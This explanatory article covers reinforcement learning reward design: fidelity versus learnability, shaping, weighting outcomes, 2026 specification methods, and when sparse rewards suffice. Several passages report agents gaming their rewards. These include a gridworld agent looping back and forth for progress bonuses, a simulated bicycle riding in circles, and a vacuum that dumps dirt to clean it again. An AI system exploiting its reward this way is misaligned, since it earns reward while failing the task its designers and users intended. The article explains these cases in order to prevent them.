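# Designing Rewards That State the Task and Can Still Be Learned From

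## What a reward function does and why designers compromise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action, and the reward function is the rule that computes it. Researchers have used the method to play Go, chess, poker and StarCraft, to cool data centres and to fine-tune language models. In each case, someone first had to write a reward function, which defined the task for the learning algorithm. The function that describes a task most exactly may give the algorithm almost nothing to learn from, and one that is easier to learn from may describe a slightly different task.

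### States, actions and returns

The field's usual toy problem is a gridworld, such as a five-by-five grid of cells where the agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one. The *state* is the cell the agent occupies. The *actions* are moves north, south, east and west, and a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Examples are "go east until the wall, then north" and "pick any direction at random". An *episode* is one run, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or the time limit runs out.

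Now let the reward be −1 for every step until the goal. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 1 nothing shrinks, and the shortest path, eight steps long, has a return of −8. With γ = 0.99 a reward keeps about a tenth of its value after 229 steps.

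Chance usually affects the return too, through the policy or the environment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a grid in which an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so the same policy's return varies from run to run. The algorithm therefore tries to maximize the *expected* return, the average over all such runs.

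A reinforcement learning agent maximizes return, the discounted sum of rewards over time, rather than the reward of each step. Knox's lecture on reward design, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives an example in which the agent has only one real choice. From one state, it can take a left loop, which gives a reward of 1 and then 0, or a right loop, which gives 0 and then 2. The left loop has the better first step, but the right loop has the higher return whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

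### A reward function ranks policies

A reward function and a discount factor together rank all possible policies by expected return, before any learning takes place. *Specification fidelity* is the degree to which this ranking agrees with the ranking held by the people who want the task done.

A reward function can rank the obvious outcomes correctly and still misstate the task, as a driving example used in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) shows. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50, which looks like the right order. But a policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Knox, who uses the same figures, marks this as a mismatch with what people want. To rank that policy below staying parked, the designer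 would have to set the crash below −90. The sizes of the returns are part of the specification, so checking only that good outcomes score above bad ones is not enough.

### Reward at the goal, or reward on the way

If we enlarge the grid to 100 by 100 cells and give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else, the reward is *sparse*, meaning it is zero at almost every step. It seems to describe the task well. The shortest path to the goal is 198 steps.

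An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and one can estimate how long it will take to stumble on the goal. A standard identity links random walks to electrical circuits: if each link between neighbouring cells of an N by N grid is a one-ohm resistor, and R is the resistance from corner to corner, the walker needs 2N²R steps on average to cross. Essam and Wu (2008), in *The exact evaluation of the corner-to-corner resistance of an M x N*, resistor network, found that R is close to (4/π) ln N + 0.077. For N = 100 that gives R ≈ 5.94 and about 119,000 steps, 600 times the length of the shortest path. (On the five-by-five grid the same calculation gives about 107 steps, against eight.)

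A time limit makes the problem much worse. In 1,000 steps, a random walker typically ends up about 32 cells from its start, and its chance of reaching the far corner is below one in a billion. Until it does, every return is zero, and an algorithm that explores by random moves has no reason to favour one action over another. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) judged from their simulations that ten arrivals at the goal per 20,000 steps were enough for learning to succeed.

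Exploring a grid is also relatively easy, because the agent can undo a wrong step. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of N states with the only reward at the end. A random policy reaches that reward with probability 2^−(N−1) per episode, which for 100 states is about one chance in 6 × 10²⁹.

The obvious remedy is to give a reward of +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other. This reward is *dense*, meaning it gives informative feedback on most steps. In most cells two of the four moves lead towards the goal, so even a random agent collects a reward about every other step, and the rewards immediately distinguish good moves from bad ones.

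It also changes the task. An agent can repeatedly step away from the goal and back, collecting +1 for each return step. The table compares three behaviours under a limit of 1,000 steps, without discounting.

| Behaviour | 1 at the goal only | −1 per step | +1 per step towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal (198 steps) | 1 | −198 | 198 |
| Wandering, but arriving after 398 steps | 1 | −398 | 298 |
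| Back and forth between two cells (1,000 steps) | 0 | −1,000 | 500 |

If the aim is to arrive soon, the right-hand column has the order exactly backwards. Muslimani and colleagues put a number on this kind of agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes pairs of behaviours that a person has ranked and looks at how the returns rank the same pairs:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

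Here P counts the pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q counts those they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ those tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) keeps this scale. For the three behaviours above, the reward of −1 per step scores 1 and the reward for progress scores −1. The reward at the goal scores 0.82 without discounting, because it gives quick and slow arrivals the same return. With γ = 0.99, those returns become 0.14 and 0.02, and the score rises to 1.

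Three behaviours are a tiny sample, and the score depends on which ones are in it. If the comparison had been between the straight walk and an agent that keeps pushing against a wall, the reward for progress would have passed.

Discounting does not fix that reward at commonly used discount factors. An agent one step from the goal gets 1 for stepping in, which ends the episode. If it steps back and forth forever, its return is γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.99 it is about 50. Below 0.62, walking straight to the goal is optimal even under this reward, so a reward function does not fully specify a task without its discount factor.

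### Two jobs in one function

The *task metric* is the measure people would use to judge the finished behaviour, here the number of steps to reach the goal. A *task reward* is a reward whose sum over an episode equals or closely follows that metric, such as −1 per step. A *shaping reward* is extra reward that the designer adds only to help the agent learn. The *training reward* is what the algorithm receives, usually the sum of the task and shaping rewards.

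How much harm a shaping reward does can depend on its weight. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of −1 per step and adds a bonus *w* for each step towards the goal. Taking one step away and one step back then changes the return by *w* − 2. This detour lowers the return when *w* is below 2, so walking straight to the goal remains the best policy, but it raises the return when *w* is above 2. Nothing in the code marks this threshold, and a designer who raises the bonus until the agent starts to move could easily exceed it.

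In an example from Klassen, an agent receives −1 per step, a bonus of 3 for going the right way, and 100 at the goal. A trip forward and back nets +1, so without discounting, the agent can earn more by repeating the trip enough times than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a case from practice, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward.

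Keeping *w* below the threshold does not fully prevent misalignment either. With *w* = 1, the training reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for anything else, and the best policy on an open grid is still to walk straight to the goal. Knox nonetheless counts this function as misaligned, because its return measures how many steps the designer considered wrong, not the time taken to reach the goal. If the designer was mistaken about which steps lead there, for example because a wall forces a detour, the mistake becomes part of the task. The textbook advice is therefore to reward what one wants done, not how to do it.

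Most real projects, unlike the grid, don't distinguish the reward terms that state the task from those that help the agent learn it. According to Knox, most reinforcement learning problems have a single reward function that is already shaped. The lecture reports on eight published autonomous driving papers that used shaping, which its author and colleagues had examined in detail. None described the shaping rewards separately from the true ones, and only two acknowledged using shaping at all. When the two are combined, a rising return may mean that the agent is doing the task better, or only that it is collecting more of the shaping rewards.

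### The tradeoff

Designers accept this because fidelity is only half of what they need. The other half is *learnability*: how readily a given algorithm, with a given budget of training, finds good behaviour from a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states the tradeoff outright. At one extreme a reward is easy to optimize but poorly aligned with what the designer intends, and at the other it is well aligned but too sparse to support efficient learning. The same paper writes the designer's problem as a search for the reward function R that maximizes

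$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\,]$$

where 𝒜 is the learning algorithm, M the environment, 𝒜_M(R) the policy that comes out of training on R, and F the task metric, counted so that higher is better. The quantity to be judged is the trained policy, and R matters only through it. A reward with perfect fidelity can therefore lose. On the large grid, a goal-only reward may well leave the agent walking at random, while a flawed reward for progress, stopped at the right moment or given a modest weight, may produce an agent that arrives.

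The differences can be large even when the algorithm and training budget stay fixed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The researchers trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded.

Making a reward denser does not guarantee that an agent can learn from it. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses agents that usually take the action that looks best so far and occasionally take a random one. When the only reward is at the goal, the number of samples such an agent needs grows exponentially with the distance to the goal. Small rewards along the shortest path make the problem far easier, because the agent only has to find its way from one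 to the next. If the small rewards lead somewhere else, the number of samples needed grows exponentially again.

The compromise is not always worth making. Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, 30 times with each of two rewards, using the same algorithm and settings. The dense reward was minus the distance to the target, plus 1 for each step inside it. The plain reward was −1 per step until the arm came to rest on the target, which they describe as an extreme form of sparse reward because its value never changes. The arm learned faster with the dense reward, but the final policies trained on −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast in the easier version of the task and twice as fast in the harder one. In the harder version they even scored better on the dense reward itself. The arm could learn from −1 per step because it could find the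 target by chance often enough. The two set-ups also differed in when an episode ended, so the choice of reward may not explain all of the difference in final behaviour.

Designers can't easily work out in advance how to balance fidelity against learnability, because the expression above depends on the result of a whole training run. So they use an *outer loop* in which they propose a reward, train an agent on it, judge what the agent does, and revise the reward. The inner loop consists of the learning algorithm's own updates, and each pass through the outer loop usually takes at least one complete training run.

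## Writing down what counts as success

The outer loop needs a first reward to start from. The textbook rule is to reward results, not methods. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate this with chess in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard text on reinforcement learning. The designer should reward the agent for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because an agent that earns reward for captures might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

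Russell and Norvig give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook. If the designer measures success by the amount of dirt the robot cleans up in an eight-hour shift, the robot can score highest by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. They suggest instead giving one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity use and noise. The mistake is easy to make because "dirt cleaned up" sounds like a result, though people want it only because it usually goes along with a clean floor.

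### Where to put advice for the agent

Designers often know something about how to do the task well. Sutton and Barto recommend putting that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function, which is its estimate of the return it will get from each state. In a later section on designing reward signals, they give a formula for the second option:

$$\hat{v}(s, \mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

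Here v₀(s) is the designer's guess at the value of state s, **x**(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, and **w** is the list of weights that the agent learns. If the weights start at zero, the agent's first estimates equal the designer's guesses, and the agent then adjusts its estimates from experience.

On the grid with a reward of −1 per step, the designer could set v₀ to minus the number of cells between the agent and the goal. An agent that moves to the neighbouring cell with the best estimate would then head straight for the goal from the start. If a wall adds six steps to the route from the cells behind it, the initial estimate for those cells is six too high, but the agent can correct it from experience as long as its features can represent the correction. If the designer instead gave a bonus for each step towards the goal, the same mistake would be permanent. Russell and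 Norvig also favour giving an agent some initial knowledge, and point out that its behaviour can become effectively independent of that knowledge after enough experience.

Sutton and Barto acknowledge that this way of helping isn't guaranteed to speed up learning. They also allow an exception to the rule for agents so limited that they come closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one.

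### From outcomes to a reward function

Knox turns the rule into a procedure, though the lecture calls it only a sketch and says that the field has no best practices yet:

1. Choose the simplest set of outcome variables that separates degrees of success from failure. For each one, find a per-step version that adds up to its value for the whole episode.
2. Combine the variables in a reward function with adjustable parameters, preferably a weighted sum.
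3. Adjust the weights until the function ranks outcomes, including uncertain ones, as the designer would.
4. Evaluate the result, and go back to an earlier step whenever something turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to offices in the same building. Three variables might be enough: whether it delivers the parcel (D, which is 0 or 1), the minutes it spends outside the depot (T) and the number of collisions (C). If the robot chooses an action every six seconds, the per-step versions are 1 on the step when it hands over the parcel, 0.1 for each step outside the depot, and 1 on each step when a collision begins. (Counting every step of contact would measure how long collisions last.) Without discounting, the return is

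$$G = w_D D - w_T T - w_C C$$

Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, so we can set w_T to 1 and measure everything in minutes of robot time. We find the other two weights by asking the owner questions. Suppose the owner thinks a delivery is worth making only if it takes at most 60 minutes. Then w_D is 60, because a 60-minute delivery must have a return of 0, the same as leaving the robot in the depot. A normal 20-minute delivery has a return of 40 if nothing goes wrong. If the owner would cancel it rather than accept a collision risk above 1 in 500, then w_C/500 = 40, and w_C is 20,000.

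| Policy | Minutes | Chance of a collision | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers slowly | 25 | 1 in 2,000 | 60 − 25 − 10 = 25 |
| Delivers at normal speed | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 60 − 20 − 20 = 20 |
| Stays in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers fast | 15 | 1 in 400 | 60 − 15 − 50 = −5 |
| Goes out and gives up | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 − 20 − 20 = −40 |

The weights also have consequences that neither question covered. They make it worth spending up to two extra minutes to lower the collision risk by 1 in 10,000. If the owner would spend only half a minute, then either the owner answered one of the questions carelessly or a weighted sum of these variables doesn't fit what the owner values. Knox recommends trying "stubbornly" to make the weighted sum work before giving it up.

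Sometimes a designer only needs to change the variable that the reward measures. Russell and Norvig point out that a mediocre but steady cleaner can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that works energetically and takes long breaks. With two squares, the first robot might always keep one clean, while the second keeps both clean half the time and neither clean the other half. If each clean square earns one point per step, both robots average one point. A designer who prefers the steady cleaner could subtract the squared number of dirty squares at each step, for an average penalty of 1 for the first robot and 2 for the second.

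The answers also depend on whom the designer asks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists passengers, manufacturers, regulators and nearby pedestrians among those with a stake in the reward. People who use the corridors might well want a higher w_C than the robot's owner.

A large collision weight can make learning harder. An untrained robot collides often, so it may learn that staying in the depot earns more reward than driving, and never improve. Knox and colleagues discuss this problem for cars and suggest starting from a good enough policy, or adding explicit shaping that penalizes collisions lightly at first and raises the penalty to its true value as the policy improves. The weight in the task reward should not depend on how well the agent currently drives.

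*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) formally defines two ways that choosing the simplest set of variables can go wrong. A specification is underspecified if behaviour other than the intended behaviour is also optimal under it, so the agent may do something unexpected. It is overspecified if a smaller specification would have singled out the intended behaviour just as well, and the excess may rule out good solutions that the designer didn't think of. In the paper's preliminary user study, people without AI expertise specified rewards about as well as they specified goals, though they strongly preferred goals.

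### Returns with a plain meaning

Knox recommends designing rewards so that people can interpret the return. If the reward is −1 per step, the return is minus the number of steps to the goal. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. Anyone can check these numbers by counting steps or wins. For example, if the logged mean return is −14 but the agent takes an average of 20 steps to reach the goal, there is a bug.

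When a reward has a plain meaning, it is also easier to notice when people disagree about the task. Sutton and Barto say the natural rewards for chess are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The expected return is then the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a player who draws every game scores the same as one who wins half and loses half. A tournament player who needs a win can see at once that this is the wrong measure for them.

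Discounting makes a return harder to read. Sutton and Barto describe two ways to reward an agent for balancing a pole on a cart. If the agent gets +1 for every step before the pole falls, the undiscounted return is the number of steps, K. If it gets −1 for the fall and the return is discounted, the return is about −γ^(K−1). Both returns rank a longer run above a shorter one, but only the first is measured in steps. For γ = 0.99, balancing for 200 steps scores 200 in the first version and −0.14 in the second.

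Knox therefore recommends leaving discounting out of the specification for tasks with episodes. Another reason is that people don't seem to discount outcomes exponentially. For the delivery robot, a safe 20-minute delivery takes 200 steps and has an undiscounted return of 40. With γ = 0.999 the return is 31, but with γ = 0.99 it falls to −0.5, so the delivery ranks below staying in the depot. The learning algorithm may still need a discount factor for stability, and setting it to 0.99 would still push the robot towards staying put. But the designer could then recognize this as a fault in the algorithm's settings and leave the task specification unchanged.

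When a task has several outcomes, a common unit helps. The robot's return is in minutes, and Knox and colleagues propose money for driving.

### Methods from 2026

Knox's procedure leaves the designer to decide which variables to consider and which preferences to ask about. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a more systematic process for non-experts.

The designer first lists everything the task seems to require, then asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the answers are things people want for their own sake. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimize passenger discomfort". The designer then looks for measurable variables that capture these fundamental objectives. Trip duration is an easy measure of time. For collisions, the example given is peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration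 changes), which seems a poor choice on its own, because a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting someone also has a high peak.

The first step usually produces more variables than the designer wants to measure, so in the second step the designer looks for a set that is easier to measure. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the ones it affects, and gives each variable a weight for how hard it is to measure. A set *covers* a variable if it contains that variable, or if the variable has causes in the graph and the set covers all of them. Shi and Knox prove that a set covers the required variables exactly when it blocks every path to them from the variables that have no causes in the graph. Finding the covering set with the lowest total weight is therefore a minimum-cut problem, which standard network-flow algorithms solve in polynomial time.

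For the delivery robot, suppose that speed and distance from people affect collisions, while speed and route length affect the minutes. Suppose also that recording collisions takes 10 units of effort, because someone has to review video, while recording route length takes 3, distance from people 2, and speed and minutes 1 each. Recording collisions and minutes directly takes 11 units. The cover that requires the least effort is minutes, speed and distance from people, which takes 4.

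This saving is hard to reconcile with the rule about rewarding results, because the robot would now gain or lose reward for its speed and its distance from people, which are means of avoiding collisions. A weighted sum of speed and distance can't reflect that speed is dangerous mainly near people unless the designer adds a term that combines the two. If the graph omits a cause of collisions, such as a wet floor, the reward won't account for the collisions it causes. Shi and Knox also suggest adding shaping terms from further up the graph when the agent has too little to learn from, so one function may again have to both state the task and help the agent learn it.

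The third step sets the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. Each answer rules out the weights that would have ranked the pair the other way, and the program picks each question to cut the remaining region near its centre. With one unknown weight, each answer can halve the range. If w_C lies between 0 and 40,000, ten answers narrow it to a range about 40 wide. For n weights, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial region and ε is the acceptable error.

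The method never produces contradictory constraints because it discards everything that disagrees with each answer, so one wrong answer can permanently discard the true weights. Shi and Knox offer proofs and running-time bounds but no experiments or user study, so we don't yet know how well people can draw these graphs or answer these questions.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill tested a related method, EARS, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026). Learning a reward from preferences usually means training a policy, collecting judgements of what it does, updating the reward and training again, but EARS needs no runs in the environment. One language model plays the stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Given a description of the task and the available observations, they agree on a small set of features, write each one as a Python function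 and guess the range of its total over an episode.

EARS then draws a total for each feature at random from its range and treats the list of totals as an imagined episode. It selects pairs of episodes that differ in at most two features and whose ranking is still uncertain, collects a preference for each pair, and fits the weights to these preferences. Many of the imagined episodes may be physically impossible.

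The researchers used simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. They measured agreement with these functions using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient over 500 simulated episodes. In the most realistic test, a language model answered the preference questions after reading a description of the aims, and the researchers compared EARS with a model that wrote a reward function directly from the same description. For insulin treatment aimed at reducing health risks, EARS scored 0.85 and direct writing 0.27. When the aim was to reduce costs and the risk of death, the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. EARS did worse than direct writing on one of the two traffic rewards. Even with a more detailed description, EARS scored only 0.20 on that reward and 0.32 on one of the pandemic rewards.

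In another test, a known reward function supplied the preferences, and EARS matched or beat methods that learned from real episodes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues translated the known reward into preferences over imagined episodes by fitting it to the same 500 episodes they used for scoring, so this result deserves some caution. No people answered questions in either test. The researchers also did not train policies on the finished rewards, so the results address how faithfully the rewards specify the task but not whether an agent can learn from them.

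### Tasks and outcomes that don't fit

All these methods assume that some reward function can express the task. Sutton and Barto's *reward hypothesis* is a strong version of this assumption: we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests the idea for *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on earlier history. It proves that no such reward can express certain tasks.

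Their simplest example is a grid where the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's cell, no Markov reward makes exactly the four acceptable policies optimal. A smaller example, with two actions and two states that the agent visits, shows why this can happen. The agent must use a different action in each state, so there are two acceptable policies. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is optimal too.

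The designer can sometimes solve this by changing the state. If the state also included the agent's last move, a penalty for changing direction would express the grid task. A reward that depends on the whole history is more general, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning from it may be impractical.

For small, fully known environments, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people want done, so we can't infer from the experiment how often designers will face tasks with no suitable reward. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but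 no single reward that works in all of them.

Measurement is probably a more common obstacle. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, admit that it is harder to measure how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt. Knox also accepts that a learning system can't measure some of the outcomes people value. Shi and Knox suggest breaking such an objective into measurable parts, or using several substitutes at once so that the agent can't easily exploit all of them. Either way, the reward depends on how well these measures track the real outcome, which someone has to check separately.

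It can also be unclear whether something is an outcome or a method. Sutton and Barto tell designers not to reward methods, but in the same chapter they suggest a small penalty for jerky motion in a robot arm that picks up and places objects. Russell and Norvig list a comfortable trip among the aims of an automated taxi. Smooth driving could be part of that aim or only a habit of good drivers.

Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary between a real aim and a hint is not always clear, but they suggest considering what happens when the agent gains on a term. If the term measures a real aim and has the right weight, the gain may make another aim worse, but never the overall result. If the term is only a hint, the agent can gain on it while the overall result gets worse. Shi and Knox ask why smoothness matters, which leads to the passengers' comfort. A designer who wants a car without passengers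 to drive smoothly must have another reason, such as fragile cargo or tyre wear. If comfort is the only reason, jerk is a measurable substitute for it, and the penalty should apply only when someone is in the car.

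## Deciding whether the agent needs extra reward to learn

The simplest plan is to train on the task reward alone. In some published experiments, this did far worse than training on a different reward, even when measured on the task itself. In others, adding extra reward made the result worse. The most useful clue to which will happen seems to be how often the untrained agent succeeds.

### Rewards that beat the task reward by its own measure

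Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue for a separate reward by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but animals learn from food, play and exploration. The paper uses *fitness* for the measure by which the designer judges an agent's whole life, which plays the part of the task metric. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward that leads a given agent to the highest fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

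$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E\rangle}\,[\,F(h)\,]$$

Here A is the agent with its learning algorithm, and r_A is a reward function from the set of candidates 𝓡_A. E is an environment drawn from the distribution P, h is the history of the agent's life in E while it learns from r_A, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The candidates include a reward equal to fitness, so the best candidate does at least as well as that reward on average. F also counts the early part of the agent's life, when it still performs poorly, so a reward that only speeds up learning can score higher even if both rewards would eventually lead to the same policy.

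Singh and colleagues' first test was the Hungry-Thirsty domain, a six-by-six grid divided by barriers into four connected rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations vary between environments but stay fixed for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. The agent can move (though moves sometimes fail), eat at the food and drink at the water. Eating removes its hunger for one step. Drinking removes its thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each later step, and a thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not increase it directly.

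To eat, the agent must drink, cross the grid and reach the food before it gets thirsty again. The corners are at least five moves apart, so even an agent that takes the shortest route can eat on arrival at most 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An agent that moves at random will rarely eat.

The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. They judged each one at its best learning rate and exploration rate. This one gave the highest fitness:

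| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 higher on each step when the agent isn't thirsty, which encourages it to drink. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone penalized thirst this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but then it ate too little.

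The negative values also encourage exploration. An agent given a reward of zero for being hungry and a positive reward for eating did very poorly, presumably because its initial value estimates were close to zero. If ordinary steps have negative rewards, actions the agent hasn't tried look better than those it has, so it explores. The designer could get this effect without changing the reward by raising the initial estimates. With γ = 0.99, raising them all by 5 is equivalent to subtracting 0.05 from every reward.

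In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of its 20,000 steps. During that time, the agent could learn nothing from a reward based only on eating. The best of about 54,000 candidate rewards penalized a hungry step less when a box was half open, so the agent had already learned to open boxes by the time the food appeared.

These experiments don't count the steps needed to find the reward. Running a single life with each of the 3,240 candidates takes 243 million steps, while training one agent on the task reward takes 75,000. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call results "weak mitigation" if they show only that a helpful reward exists.

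### Why the agent's limits matter

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute the gain from extra reward to the agent's limits. They used a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent learns a model of the grid and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From some positions, it needs to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm.

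Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the agent hadn't taken recently in the same state, and tuned its weight separately for each planning depth. The bonus helped most at intermediate depths, where it sometimes improved behaviour as much as two more steps of planning. It couldn't help at depth zero, where the agent acts at random whatever the reward is, or at depth eight or more, where the task reward already produced the best behaviour. They conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward separate from the task reward.

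In another version, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but it saw the worm only when standing on it and kept no record of where it had looked. Trained on the task reward, it usually got stuck and ate about two worms in 200,000 steps. It ate about 1,200 when it moved at random and about 14,900 when trained on the best reward that included the bonus. The bonus was very effective, but giving the agent a memory worked better. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had already checked ate about 23,000.

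Designers can't always remove the limit. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planned a trial of Oralytics, a smartphone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm would decide whether to send each of about 72 people a message. Because they would have so little data, the researchers chose a *bandit* algorithm, which chooses actions based only on their immediate reward. They expected that a message would never make the next brushing session worse, but thought that too many messages would lead people to ignore them. A bandit rewarded only for brushing wouldn't limit messages to prevent this.

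The task metric Q is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180 per session. The algorithm receives Q − C as its reward, where C is a penalty that applies only when it sends a message. C is 100 if the person has been brushing well and has recently received messages at more than about half of the decision times. It rises by another 100 for anyone who has received them more than about 80% of the time. These penalties are large, since a message has to add 100 seconds of good brushing to offset a penalty of 100.

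In simulations, brushing was worst without the penalty in every setting, both for the average person and at the 25th percentile. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers based the simulated people on 13 real ones who had never received messages, so they had to assume how people would respond. They also made the simulated people lose interest at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalty. They ran the simulations before the trial, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped real patients.

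### When the plain reward is enough

In earlier simulations by Vasan and colleagues, a reward of −1 per step gave a better final policy than a dense reward, and this result carried over to real robots. The team used −1 per step to train two robot arms and two small wheeled robots from scratch to reach a target using camera images. All four learned the task, with 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience per run. On the two arms, the policies were slightly faster than those trained with a dense reward and stayed on the target longer.

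In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on the much harder tasks of a standard assembly board. The 20 tasks include pushing pegs into holes and threading nuts onto bolts. The reward was 1 when the part came within a millimetre of its final position, minus a small penalty for large, fast or forceful movements. For comparison, they added dense reward terms for bringing the gripper close to the part and for turning the part the right way.

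| Success rate | Reward for completion | With dense terms |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nut, with its own policy | at most 0.3% | 45.0% |
| Average of 20 tasks, each with its own policy | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| One policy for all 20 tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |

A policy trained only on the smallest nut needed the dense terms to learn to thread it. But a single policy trained on all the tasks learned to thread the same nut without them, presumably because it could reuse skills from easier parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dense terms hurt joint training because they favour different partial solutions for different shapes. They took the weights of those terms from earlier work, so better-tuned weights might have worked better. At the largest scale, with 256,000 parallel simulations, the gap was smaller, at 97.4% against 77.4%.

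Learning from the plain reward also depended on where episodes started. Some began with the part on the table, others with it already in the gripper or nearly in place. The training program sampled more often from starting states where the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. When it sampled the same states uniformly, success at the largest scale fell from 97.4% to 84.3%. These rates include the easy starts, so they may overstate how often the robot succeeds with a part lying on the table. All the results come from simulation. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced the varied starting states but combined them with a generic dense reward.

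Without such help, the same algorithms can fail completely. Zhang and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025), PPO failed to learn from the sparse task reward alone but succeeded with dense rewards. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) reports that neither PPO nor SAC, the algorithm Vasan and colleagues used, ever succeeded at a robot task called Unlock. A method guided by a graded measure of how close each attempt came to meeting a formal description of the task succeeded 87.67% of the time.

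Starting from a policy that already has some skill is another way to avoid shaping. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a pretrained robot model that learns from experience with one reward for essentially any task: −1 per step, 0 on success and a large penalty for failure. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) also trains robots on sparse rewards, but says the pretrained policy should already include workable solutions, even if they are imprecise. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful ones more likely.

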